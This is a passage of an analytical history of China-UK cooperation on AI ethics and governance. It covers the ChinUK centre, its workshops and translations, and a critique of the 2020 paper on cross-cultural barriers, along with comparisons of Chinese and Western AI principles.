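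The centre's two directors described it differently. Zeng talked about building bridges between Eastern and Western perspectives and about "Human-AI Symbiosis", the idea behind the Beijing AI Principles. Price emphasised safety and thought China's voice would be just as important as its technology. Neither mentioned AGI or existential risk in his published statement.

British and Chinese officials attended the ceremony. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs at CASIA, lists among the attendees Anthony Myers, head of digital and cyber policy at the British embassy, and Xiuquan Li, deputy director of an AI research centre at China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The deputy director of BAAI, Zhe Liu and a representative of the Berggruen Institute also attended. Both governments evidently knew about ChinUK and were willing to have officials attend.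 Their presence didn't amount to official backing, and the partners didn't announce funding from either government.

Planning may have begun well before November, but the evidence is uncertain. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* is dated 24 April 2019, a month before the release of the Beijing AI Principles. However, its web address shows that it was the site's first post. Blogging software often creates such a post automatically when somebody sets up a site, and the owner can replace the text later. The date may therefore be when the site was set up rather than when the plan was written, so it is not reliable evidence that ChinUK came before the principles.

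The plan shows that the founders intended to investigate AI's "Risks, Safety, Ethics, and Governance" from a social and a technical side. They named two lines of research. One was to link and analyse ethical principles from around the world, which would continue the survey that Zeng and colleagues published in 2018. The other was to build technical models for AI with low risk and high safety. ChinUK's own list of highlights includes no such technical work.

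The centre seems to have had few resources of its own, and was probably closer to a network with a shared name than to a conventional research centre. ChinUK's own description includes no budget, grant or dedicated staff. Its two co-directors, six collaborating fellows and six research fellows all had posts elsewhere. The research fellows all worked at CASIA, and two of them, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, had written the 2018 survey with Zeng. The collaborating fellows included Yang Liu, Zhe Liu and Song, as well as the philosopher Vincent Müller and the AI researcher Pascale Fung.

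### The dialogue between the academies

Zeng and Price both contributed to an online dialogue on AI on 28–29 September 2020. The Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not ChinUK, organised it as part of a wider series of policy discussions. The Royal Society published an anonymous summary in April 2021 and did not present it as the view of any participant.

The participants spent most of the two days on current technology, such as medical imaging, weather forecasting and the energy that AI consumes. On ethics, they discussed differences between the two countries during the pandemic. People in China needed a health code on their phones to show they were healthy, while Britain used a contact-tracing app designed to protect privacy. They also discussed harmony, a theme of the Beijing AI Principles that they thought Western principles lacked.

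According to the summary, some researchers expected brain-inspired models of empathy to make AI safer. Others cautioned that talk of AGI could feed public fears and put the benefits of existing AI at risk. The Royal Society added that researchers from both countries were working with CFI on long-term strategic research into the risks of AGI.

The Royal Society gave the clearest statement that the Cambridge partnership dealt with AGI, the subject that had first drawn existential-risk researchers to China. The statement is brief, and it is hard to check because it names no project, researcher or publication. ChinUK's highlights include nothing specifically on AGI. The work may have consisted of conversations and drafts that never led to a joint publication.

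The participants also suggested fellowships for research combining science, ethics and philosophy, with an emphasis on contact between early-career scientists. This was practical, since the same few senior people had appeared at almost every event so far. There is no evidence that ChinUK ever ran such a scheme.

In 2020, CFI researchers took part in a separate international workshop on AI ethics and sustainable development. Gal gave an overview of AI ethics in Asia, and Adrian Weller spoke about fairness in machine learning. ChinUK lists both talks as highlights.

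### The translation series and the later workshops

Price stepped down as co-director in 2021 and became honorary director. ÓhÉigeartaigh replaced him, and that year he and Zeng started a series of translations to introduce important documents on AI ethics to readers in other languages. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* lists five documents in two volumes:

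| Volume | Document | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | China's national governance principles for AI (June 2019) | Chinese, English |
| 0 | Beijing AI Principles | Chinese, English |
| 1 | World Health Organization guidance on contact-tracing technology | English, Chinese |
| 1 | The 2020 joint paper | English, Chinese, Japanese |
| 1 | A survey report on facial recognition and public health | English, Chinese |

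The choice of documents was narrow for a series with such a broad aim. Zeng had helped to write both sets of Chinese principles and the joint paper, and BAAI's ethics centre had produced the facial recognition report with ChinUK. Only the World Health Organization's guidance came from outside the editors' circle. English versions of both sets of principles had been available since 2019. The Japanese version of the joint paper was probably more useful, because it reached readers the original might not have.

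Chinese readers got only a little of the existential-risk field's thinking from the series. The Beijing clause was the only passage in either set of principles to mention superintelligence. The joint paper had a short passage near its end on the worry that superintelligent systems might put civilisation at risk if people developed them without enough attention to safety. None of the five documents was mainly about that danger.

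On 4 December 2021 Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh held a workshop on cooperation between cultures. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* lists four organisers: Zeng's centre at CASIA, CFI, a Tsinghua University centre and a network on AI for sustainable development. The workshop was almost certainly the 75-minute session in Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) that had the same theme and three of the same organisers.

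The forum gave the partnership a more official setting than before. Vice-ministers of science and of industry spoke at the opening, as did an arms-control official from the foreign ministry. Zeng moderated the session on culture. His six panellists were ÓhÉigeartaigh, Müller, Gal, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, the former UN official Amandeep Singh Gill and Mark Findlay of Singapore Management University. They discussed distrust, misunderstanding and the role of culture in cooperation. The officials had come for the whole forum, so their presence is little evidence of their interest in this session.

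Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh also chaired a third workshop, in 2022. Its nine speakers had links to Britain, New Zealand, the United States, Malaysia, South Africa, Brazil and Russia. They included a Brazilian diplomat and the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics, who also worked for Sberbank, a large Russian bank. The panel discussed common values, national priorities and how to build an inclusive global network. One question was which fields of AI were risky enough to need special attention, but none of the questions was specifically about AGI.

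The workshops had become more international since 2019, but Zeng was the only chair or speaker from a mainland Chinese institution in 2021 and 2022. Peking University, Fudan and the Berggruen Institute's China Center had all sent people to Cambridge earlier. The later workshops brought foreign experts together under a Chinese host and gave Western researchers fewer chances to hear Chinese scholars disagree with one another.

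The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), published on 5 January, described the series as ongoing. There is no clear record of a fourth workshop, another volume of translations or any other ChinUK activity since then. Neither partner seems to have announced that the centre had closed. By November 2025 Zeng was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance while still working at CASIA, according to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025). He had evidently continued working on AI governance through other institutions.

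### The Oxford strand

Researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put more effort into learning what Chinese people were already writing. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the institute's 2018 report on Chinese AI, started the ChinAI newsletter the same year, in which he translated and discussed Chinese writing on AI for English-speaking readers. One of the first works he highlighted was a Tencent Research Institute book on AI strategy, which dealt at length with ethics and governance but had received little coverage in English.

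Ding's translations met a greater need than ChinUK's because many leading Chinese researchers could read English, but far fewer Western researchers could read Chinese. He was also free to choose material unconnected to an official partner, so his readers could see arguments among Chinese companies, journalists and academics as well as finished statements of principle.

Helen Toner lived in Beijing in 2018 and studied the Chinese AI scene as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Her stay gave a Western AI policy specialist direct experience of China, but it was an individual research visit and produced no joint institution like ChinUK. She later joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

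Brian Tse, who was also affiliated with the Oxford centre, translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter dealt with the danger of a race much more directly than anything in ChinUK's two volumes.

The Center for Long-term Priorities set up the Tianxia Fellowship, named after a Chinese term for "all under heaven", to train people rather than produce texts. Its subjects included AI safety and governance. It was a separate programme from Oxford's but shared the existential-risk field's interest in the long term. Unlike ChinUK's workshops, which were for established experts, it gave newcomers a way into the subject.

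## How does the 2020 paper argue that cultural barriers can be overcome?

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), the scholars behind ChinUK, argued that people often overestimate how far Eastern and Western values conflict, and that countries can cooperate even where the conflict is real. The paper grew out of the July 2019 workshop in Cambridge.

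The 2020 paper defines cross-cultural cooperation as "groups from different cultures and nations working together" to ensure that AI benefits society. This would include engineers from two countries designing a safer system together, or officials negotiating a standard. The definition doesn't require every country to follow the same norms, and it allows that some subjects need no international agreement. It is easier to be optimistic about cooperation in this sense than about a treaty, because it includes activities as small as a workshop.

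The paper deals mainly with Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. These regions led in AI and had the most say over its rules. They included 22 of the 28 countries taking part in the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will affect every society, and competition could lead countries and companies to invest too little in safety. Some cooperation across cultures is therefore essential.
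2. Mistrust is one of the biggest obstacles, especially between the United States and China.
3. Misunderstanding causes part of this mistrust, and it matters more, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. Better mutual knowledge would therefore help.
4. Some fundamental disagreements will remain, but countries don't have to agree about every use of AI.
5. Where they do have to agree, they can sometimes settle on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it.
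6. International networks of experts have influenced powerful governments and companies before, so rules of this kind could have real effects.
7. Academics can talk across borders more freely than officials or company staff, so universities should build these networks early, before mistrust becomes entrenched.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues claimed that misunderstanding plays a larger part in mistrust than people think, not that it is the main cause. This is hard to test because it depends on how large a part people thought it played. The paper had no measure of that and relied on examples. Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence.

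### The barriers

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues traced the mistrust to political tension between the United States and China, which encouraged people to describe AI as a race, and to the belief that Eastern and Western philosophy lead to irreconcilable values, for instance on privacy.

US officials' language made things worse. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defence, told staff that plenty of people talk about the threat from AI but "we want to be the threat". Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described China as the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian".

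The paper also mentions controversial uses of AI as a possible cause of mistrust, including the tracking of China's Uighur minority and American systems for immigration control and criminal risk assessment. These examples fit poorly with an argument about misunderstanding, because someone who mistrusts Chinese AI because the police use it to track Uighurs may understand the situation correctly.

Another barrier is that, even if many groups accept a set of principles, it is hard to make powerful actors such as the United States, China or a large multinational company follow them.

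Standards also need to allow for local variation. Cultures may weigh healthcare trade-offs very differently, so a global standard could mean one or two countries imposing their values on the rest. But separate rules could be dangerous in military matters. If armies automate their decisions, events may move faster than people can judge them, and a small clash could escalate. Each country might gain an advantage from the technology while all of them became less secure. Common rules also matter when companies develop a system in one region and sell it in another.

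The remaining barriers are practical. Researchers live far apart, immigration rules restrict their travel, and language limits what they can read, especially for those in the West.

### Privacy and social credit

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the common Western belief that China cares little about data privacy might be out of date. The Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing to meet privacy standards. In December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named 41 more that had to change how they handled data. A year earlier, Shandong province had brought a major case against 11 companies for misusing personal information.

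The Chinese habit of treating the whole West as if it were the United States also causes errors, because Europe and the United States think about privacy and regulate it quite differently.

These examples show that Chinese authorities restrain companies, but not that anything restrains the authorities themselves, which is what many Western critics worry about. A government can punish an app for collecting too much data and still collect a great deal itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accepted that deep disagreements would remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state. Better information would therefore make the argument about privacy more accurate, but it might not make the two sides trust each other more.

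ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' second example is China's social credit system. According to the research they cited, it was a collection of separate schemes, and financial institutions gave most of the scores. Many of the measures were meant to tackle problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. Western politicians and journalists had described the system as Orwellian, often imagining a single score for each of China's 1.4 billion citizens. Other researchers noted that blacklists and widespread surveillance also exist in democracies such as the United States.

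This is a better example because many people had a basic fact wrong. However, a fragmented system can still treat people unfairly, and American blacklists don't make Chinese ones acceptable. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected some concerns to be justified, and wanted critics to start from how the system works.

Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. This is the paper's most convincing example of a harmful error, though it gets only one sentence. Such an error could easily contribute to an AI race, and a correct figure would fix it.

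Correcting a misunderstanding doesn't always increase trust, though. The paper also mentions that Western observers repeatedly failed to predict whether China would liberalise. Many had expected it to become more like the West, so learning the truth gave them less reason for trust. The argument works only if misunderstandings mostly make the other side look worse than it is, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues didn't show this.

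### "The world's primary AI innovation center"

The most detailed example is a phrase in the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China becomes "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues objected that the original meant only "a primary AI innovation center of the world". They also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, who told an audience that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 and that the Chinese government had said so.

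The Chinese phrase in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles and seldom marks plurals, so the translator has to choose between "a" and "the". 主要 can mean "primary", "main" or "major". Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council used it in 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", where it clearly covers several countries, and this supports reading the phrase as "a major". But the drafters could have added 之一, "one of", and they didn't. "A major AI innovation centre" is probably the better translation, but DigiChina's is defensible.

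The paper's published source for the softer reading is Fu (2019), in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that China wanted to become a global centre, not the only one. Her words were "a major innovation center", so the phrase that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted and credited to her isn't in her article. Participants in the Cambridge workshop had also given them that translation. They cited Fu by her given name, as Ying.

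Fu first made the point in Beijing in November 2019, on a panel that included Schmidt. In the Chinese text of her remarks, published in *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2020), she used 之一 ("one of"), the words missing from the plan. Her reading is useful because she knew Chinese policy well, but it is not neutral, because she was defending that policy to a foreign audience more than two years after the plan's release.

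The stronger reading appeared before DigiChina's translation of 1 August 2017. On 21 July, the day after the plan's release, Wang (2017) told the English-language audience of China's state broadcaster CGTN, in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, that the country expected to be "the world's premier AI innovation center". Wang drew partly on Reuters, so the wording may have come from a Western news agency, but the state broadcaster's editors evidently saw nothing wrong with it.

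Others translated the phrase differently. On the same day, Yicai Global's *China issues guidelines on developing AI* used the softer "a global innovation center", and AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* used "leading world center". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation of the plan, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". The OECD's policy database entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, also has "the" and "primary". Experienced translators and journalists disagreed, as one would expect with an ambiguous phrase.

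The difference between "a" and "the" matters little in the plan as a whole. The State Council wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage, reach a world-leading level overall by 2030 and occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology. Even with the softer phrase, a reader would still see that the government intended to compete for the lead. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a vice minister of science similarly described the plan as a step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

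ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also thought that China's economic and social needs had motivated the plan more than a wish for international superiority. The plan has plenty about an ageing population, healthcare, education and the environment, but the State Council discussed international competition first and treated it as a matter of national security. It is difficult to say which motive mattered more.

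Schmidt's error is easier to judge because neither translation supports what he said. Being the main centre of innovation is different from dominating an industry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues didn't show that he had relied on DigiChina's version, and a better translation might not have prevented the error. They admitted that the change in wording was small in one sense but thought that its connotations mattered. That is fair, but Schmidt's claim is a better example of exaggeration than of a translation problem.

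Correcting old errors can also easily introduce new ones. Royer's summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Research summary* (2020), attributed the disputed phrase to the Beijing AI Principles, which contain nothing like it.

Similar disputes have continued. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 (translated by CSET, 2025) sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, such as a penetration rate above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* interpreted the plan as mainly aiming to change China's own economy and society, and noted that it doesn't mention the military. Johnson (2025) disagreed about Beijing's wider intentions, arguing that it sees AGI as a tool of international power as well as of modernisation at home. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, an online discussion of the five-year plan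 published in 2026, one participant found a key phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and hesitated to rely on a machine translation. Better translation would help with that ambiguity, but it probably wouldn't settle the disagreement over Beijing's intentions.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on values

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrowed two ideas to explain how people with different values can accept the same rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges often do this when they reach the same verdict for different reasons or leave the deepest reasons unstated. The philosopher John Rawls wrote about overlapping consensus, in which groups support the same norm, each for its own reasons.

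Another philosopher, Charles Taylor, applied the second idea to human rights. Buddhism and most Western philosophies differ greatly over the importance of the individual human agent and its place in the cosmos. Taylor argued that both can still provide a basis for the same rights.

To see how the two ideas differ, suppose that British and Chinese regulators are considering a robot that keeps elderly patients company. Some patients have begun to believe that the robot loves them, a danger that Zhe Liu raised in Geneva. The regulators agree that the robot must regularly remind patients that it is a machine. If they leave the reasons open, they have an incompletely theorised agreement. It covers only this robot, and they may decide the next case differently.

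They would have an overlapping consensus if each side could also defend the rule on its own moral grounds, without having to convert the others. One regulator might think that deceiving patients violates their autonomy. Another might take a Confucian view that children have a duty to care for their parents and a machine shouldn't pretend to take the children's place. A third might care only about results and fear that patients will follow bad advice from something they love.

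Now suppose a patient with dementia is calm only when he believes the robot is his daughter. The regulator who cares about results might allow the deception, while the one who cares about autonomy might not. The Confucian regulator could go either way. The regulators agree in ordinary cases but not in a hard one like this, because their different reasons now support different answers.

Pak-Hang Wong had already objected that norms with different justifications risk becoming too "thin", with no moral content left. Johnny Søraker had considered a related worry, that practical agreements may be fragile because nothing substantial supports them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied, following Søraker's answer, that a norm becomes more robust when several moral traditions support it. They agreed with Wong that it would be worrying if an agreement had little moral reasoning behind it or if one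 culture had forced it on the others. They cited Taylor's account of human rights as evidence that a better kind of agreement is possible.

The reply only partly answers the charge of fragility. Having several justifications makes a norm safer if any one of them is enough to sustain it, but an agreement between two countries needs both to keep supporting it. If China's reasons for the robot rule no longer hold, Britain's reasons won't keep China in the agreement. Rawls was also thinking of citizens who live under the same institutions, whereas Britain and China have no common court that could settle what their rule means.

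The objection that the agreement is thin is harder to answer. Governments with very different records endorse human rights, so we can learn little from endorsement alone about what a norm requires of them. The reply is most persuasive for specific rules, because an inspector can check whether a robot gives its reminder more easily than whether it respects dignity.

Existing AI principles support the argument less than they seem to. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed out that the Beijing AI Principles share much of their language with Western lists, but this is agreement on abstractions, and Sunstein's idea was that people can agree on cases while disagreeing about abstractions. As the paper itself warns, countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently in practice. To show that practical agreement is possible, the paper would need a case in which Chinese and Western institutions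 reached the same decision about a particular system, and it doesn't include one.

The paper cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can make important agreements without sharing fundamental values. The treaty does show this, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it is an awkward model for an agreement meant to bind the countries that lead in AI.

### Can experts change what powerful countries do?

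To show that agreements could influence the powerful, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited research on epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts whose shared understanding of a problem can inform several governments. The political scientist Peter Haas had credited one such community with coordinating national policies to protect the ozone layer. Emanuel Adler had described how arms control experts gave the United States and the Soviet Union a common understanding of the nuclear problem.

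The ozone experts had several advantages. By the mid-1980s they had identified a specific cause, a family of industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, and instruments in Antarctica were measuring the damage. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes could be developed. Experts could therefore tell governments what to cut and later check whether the cuts were working. Governments agreed on the first limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

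The arms control experts had a harder political problem, but it was clear what had to be controlled. Missiles can be counted, and satellites let each side check many of the other's claims. Neither government needed persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous, since each already faced thousands of them. The American experts had close links with their own government. Adler's subtitle refers to *national* epistemic communities. Ideas could develop among experts in one country and then spread to the other, so his case is weaker support for an international network than it first appears.

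AI ethicists in 2020 had few of these advantages. Their field covered weapons, hospitals, hiring and face recognition, and had no agreed measure of harm. There was no single thing to ban, such as a chemical, because the same methods and computer chips serve good and bad purposes. Nobody could count dangerous AI systems by satellite. The experts were philosophers, lawyers, engineers and social scientists, who didn't share a body of knowledge and disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. They had some access to power, as Zeng's place on China's national committee showed, but access is less useful when the advice is unclear.

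The paper also includes examples from AI itself:

| Case | What happened | Why it is limited as a precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Researchers and campaigners helped get the subject onto the agenda at the UN; 28 countries supported a ban by 2018 | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one |
| Project Maven | Over 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it | Pressure came mainly from inside one American company |
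| European Union policy | A group of 52 experts strongly influenced the plans for regulation | The experts were European |
| US military principles | The Department of Defense adopted principles after 15 months of consultation and hired staff to apply them | Those consulted were American |

As described earlier, China supported a ban only on using autonomous weapons, not on developing them. These cases show that experts and employees can influence an agenda, and sometimes a company's decision, but none shows Chinese and Western experts jointly changing either side's policy.

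ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that the European and American groups were regional, but argued that the similarity of principles around the world suggests considerable contact between experts. It does, though drafters can also arrive at similar lists by reading each other's documents or by choosing words that nobody would oppose. They left a full discussion of power relations between states and companies to later research, and accepted that these relations probably form a significant barrier of their own. This leaves a large gap in the argument, since a government that understands its rival perfectly may still prefer winning to cooperating.

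### What became of the recommendations

The recommendations were for academics and their institutions, and were much more modest than the problem. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues made four:

| Recommendation | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Research agendas that need cooperation between cultures | The Cambridge team planned more of this work, but there is no clear record of the joint studies proposed |
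| Translation of important papers and reports | Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh started a series, which reached five documents |
| Major conferences that move between continents | Some did, but organisers had begun this before the paper |
| Joint or exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers | There is no sign that ChinUK set one up |

Translation was the most successful of the recommendations. It was the cheapest to carry out and the only one that a few people could manage without a new institution. The dispute over the 2017 plan showed that readers needed several good translations of the same important document to compare, but the series didn't provide them. Fu similarly suggested that China publish proper translations alongside its major documents.

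The paper's research agenda was its most ambitious part. It proposed that scholars compare what people in different cultures hope for and fear from AI, and that they test claims about differences in values against evidence, which would have addressed the weakest part of the paper's own argument. It also proposed that international groups work out how to share research, expertise and data on AI safety. CSER reported that the team was seeking to expand its work on these topics. People at the 2021 and 2022 workshops could discuss some of them, but in panels rather than through joint studies.

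Some leading AI conferences were already moving between regions. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence had met in Beijing in 2013 and Macau in 2019. Another, ICLR, had chosen Ethiopia for 2020 before the paper appeared, so the paper didn't prompt that choice. The pandemic forced ICLR online that year, and it didn't meet in Africa until 2023, in Rwanda. The scholars were particularly keen for conferences on AI ethics to move too, because the field was young and its habits were still forming.

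Exchanges needed money and visas. In 2020 ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues knew of only one international programme on AI ethics and governance, the Berggruen Institute's fellowships, although the Tianxia Fellowship included the subject among others. They also supported calls for simpler visas for AI experts and wanted these to cover people who work on ethics and governance. A university centre could do little about that by itself. ChinUK had no visible budget, and the pandemic soon made travel to China very difficult, so it isn't surprising that this recommendation made the least progress.

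### Superintelligence as a limitation

Superintelligence comes up only near the end of the paper, in a section on limitations and future work. The main argument is about AI in general, and nearly all its examples come from existing systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted several passages from the Beijing AI Principles but didn't mention the clause on AGI and superintelligence. The omission is strange because Zeng had led the work of drafting the Principles, and the clause would have been good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers shared a concern.

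The short passage on future systems begins with the possibility that AI will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which could produce unprecedented inequality between countries that lead in the technology and countries that don't. It then discusses the danger of a catastrophe from superintelligence. The solution it mentions is value alignment, which means designing systems to act according to human values.

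Superintelligent AI poses a difficulty for the paper's argument that countries can agree on practical rules without agreeing on values, because anyone who wants to align such a system with humanity's values has to decide which values those are. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recognised that this would make global agreement on values much more important and urgent. They also suggested looking for ways to design systems that respect values people don't share. Their argument is therefore more useful for ordinary AI than for the technology that first led existential-risk researchers to seek partners in China.

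In an earlier passage, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought it might be easier to begin with outcomes everybody wants to avoid, because people everywhere care about safety and security. A Confucian, a liberal and a Communist Party official could all oppose a system nobody can control, and support tests or limits, without first agreeing on what a good future looks like. Such an overlapping consensus on superintelligence wouldn't settle whose values a controllable system should follow, but it could make a catastrophe less likely in the meantime.

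The paper doesn't develop this idea. It notes that most experts expected such advances to be decades away, and that building the necessary agreements could also take decades. The scholars therefore wanted cooperation on current AI to prepare people for later dangers, but none of their four recommendations was specifically about superintelligence.

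## Is misunderstanding the main barrier?

Misunderstanding is only one possible obstacle to cooperation between China and the West. The two sides may want different things from AI. The Chinese state may override whatever its scholars agree to. The United States and China may compete even if they understand each other well, and their laws may keep researchers from working together.

### Shared words and shared meanings

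Researchers who count the topics in AI principles usually find agreement. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues sorted 84 documents into 11 groups of principles, and a year later Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes across 36 influential documents. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, weren't convinced that this was a consensus, arguing that people from different cultures can accept the same principle and still understand it differently.

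To show this, they closely compared China's eight national principles of June 2019 with the seven requirements of the European Union's expert group. Many of the headings have close counterparts, and both groups wanted AI to be fair, safe and respectful of privacy. But the Europeans mainly wanted to protect individuals from particular harms, while the Chinese committee described a better society for developers to work towards. On fairness, the Europeans listed characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee wrote about upgrading all industries, narrowing the gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies.

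Pascale Fung was a collaborating fellow of ChinUK, so these doubts came from inside the Cambridge–Beijing network. She was still hopeful, and concluded in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* that the two approaches differ but don't contradict each other, and might work best together.

Fung and Etienne also emphasised a difference in tone. The European text says AI "must be fair", whereas the Chinese committee wanted developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Tone is a poor guide to what companies have to do, though. Neither text was binding, and China has since written binding rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), examined documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the Chinese references to regulatory approaches. This figure measures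 how often legislation is mentioned, not how it is enforced, but it hardly fits the idea that China prefers gentle encouragement.

A larger comparison covers the United States, where mistrust of China is worst. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The sample includes regulations, technical standards and company reports, but not international declarations, because the study was about what each country told its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by risk or type of governance. Two of them independently graded how closely the Chinese and American documents agreed on each subject, then settled any differences by discussion.

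| Agreement | Risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; trial schemes |

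A grade of "moderate" often meant that the two countries used the same term differently. American officials treated help with chemical or biological weapons as a security threat, and asked how much a model adds to what people can already find online. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, tested models for information on hazardous chemicals as part of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. On outside audits, American companies promised independent testing, while Alibaba described a neutral third party as an option for firms that couldn't do the testing themselves.

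The word "safety" has the same problem. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), experts in both countries understood some technical dangers in the same way, but Chinese experts also discussed content that "violates Socialist values" or could "incite the subversion of state power". American and Chinese officials could therefore both sign a declaration in favour of safe AI while intending to forbid quite different outputs.

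The grades are judgements, and Siddiqui and colleagues didn't formally measure how consistently the team labelled the passages. The grades are also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those were from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the United States has since rescinded. A change of policy can evidently make two countries' documents stop matching, even without any misunderstanding.

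Privacy is the clearest case of the same word carrying different meanings. The Beijing AI Principles, the national principles and the European guidelines all include it, yet it was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak agreement. Fung and Etienne explain the difference by who has to respect people's privacy. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while Chinese rules protect it from companies and malicious individuals but leave the state full access.

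Suppose a zoo installs cameras that recognise visitors' faces, and the police later put the same cameras on the street outside. A Chinese and a European regulator could agree that the zoo must ask for consent and keep the images secure. Chinese courts do hear such cases. According to MERICS, somebody sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over face recognition in 2019 and won. But the regulators would disagree about the street cameras, since the European would want to know what limits apply to the police and the Chinese regulator would have little power to impose any.

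Fung and Etienne attributed this to culture. They thought Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data because of a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of state and family. But their own paper includes Japan, which is a counterexample. It has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage, yet the Japanese trust their government less than people in many EU countries trust theirs.

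Chinese people also object to losing privacy more than this theory suggests. MERICS reports that the head of Baidu faced strong opposition online in 2018 when he claimed that people in China worry less about privacy and will often give it up if a service becomes easier to use. In a 2019 survey, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy as face recognition spread. Most of the complaints MERICS describes were about companies. Complaining about the police is presumably riskier, so the lack of similar protests against them is weak evidence of what people think. At least part of the disagreement over privacy is therefore between political systems rather than cultures.

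This complicates the 2020 paper's argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues knew that countries might interpret the same principle differently, but they saw this as another possible source of misunderstanding, which better knowledge would reduce. In the case of privacy, better knowledge instead shows that an apparent agreement isn't real.

The problem extends beyond China and the West. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts from ten countries, none of them China, to define five common AI values in their own cultural context. The experts described privacy as more collective than individual, and fairness as more about equal access than equal outcomes. The sample is small, but it suggests that dividing the world into East and West is too simple.

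### The power of the state

MERICS raises a harder objection, that Chinese institutions would have strong reasons to ignore fairness even if scholars in Beijing and Cambridge meant exactly the same thing by it. The Communist Party puts national security and stability above privacy and individual rights, so its leaders see no contradiction between ethical principles and mass surveillance. Chinese AI companies depend on the government for support and often for sales. A company that refused to supply the police could lose a major customer and anger its regulators.

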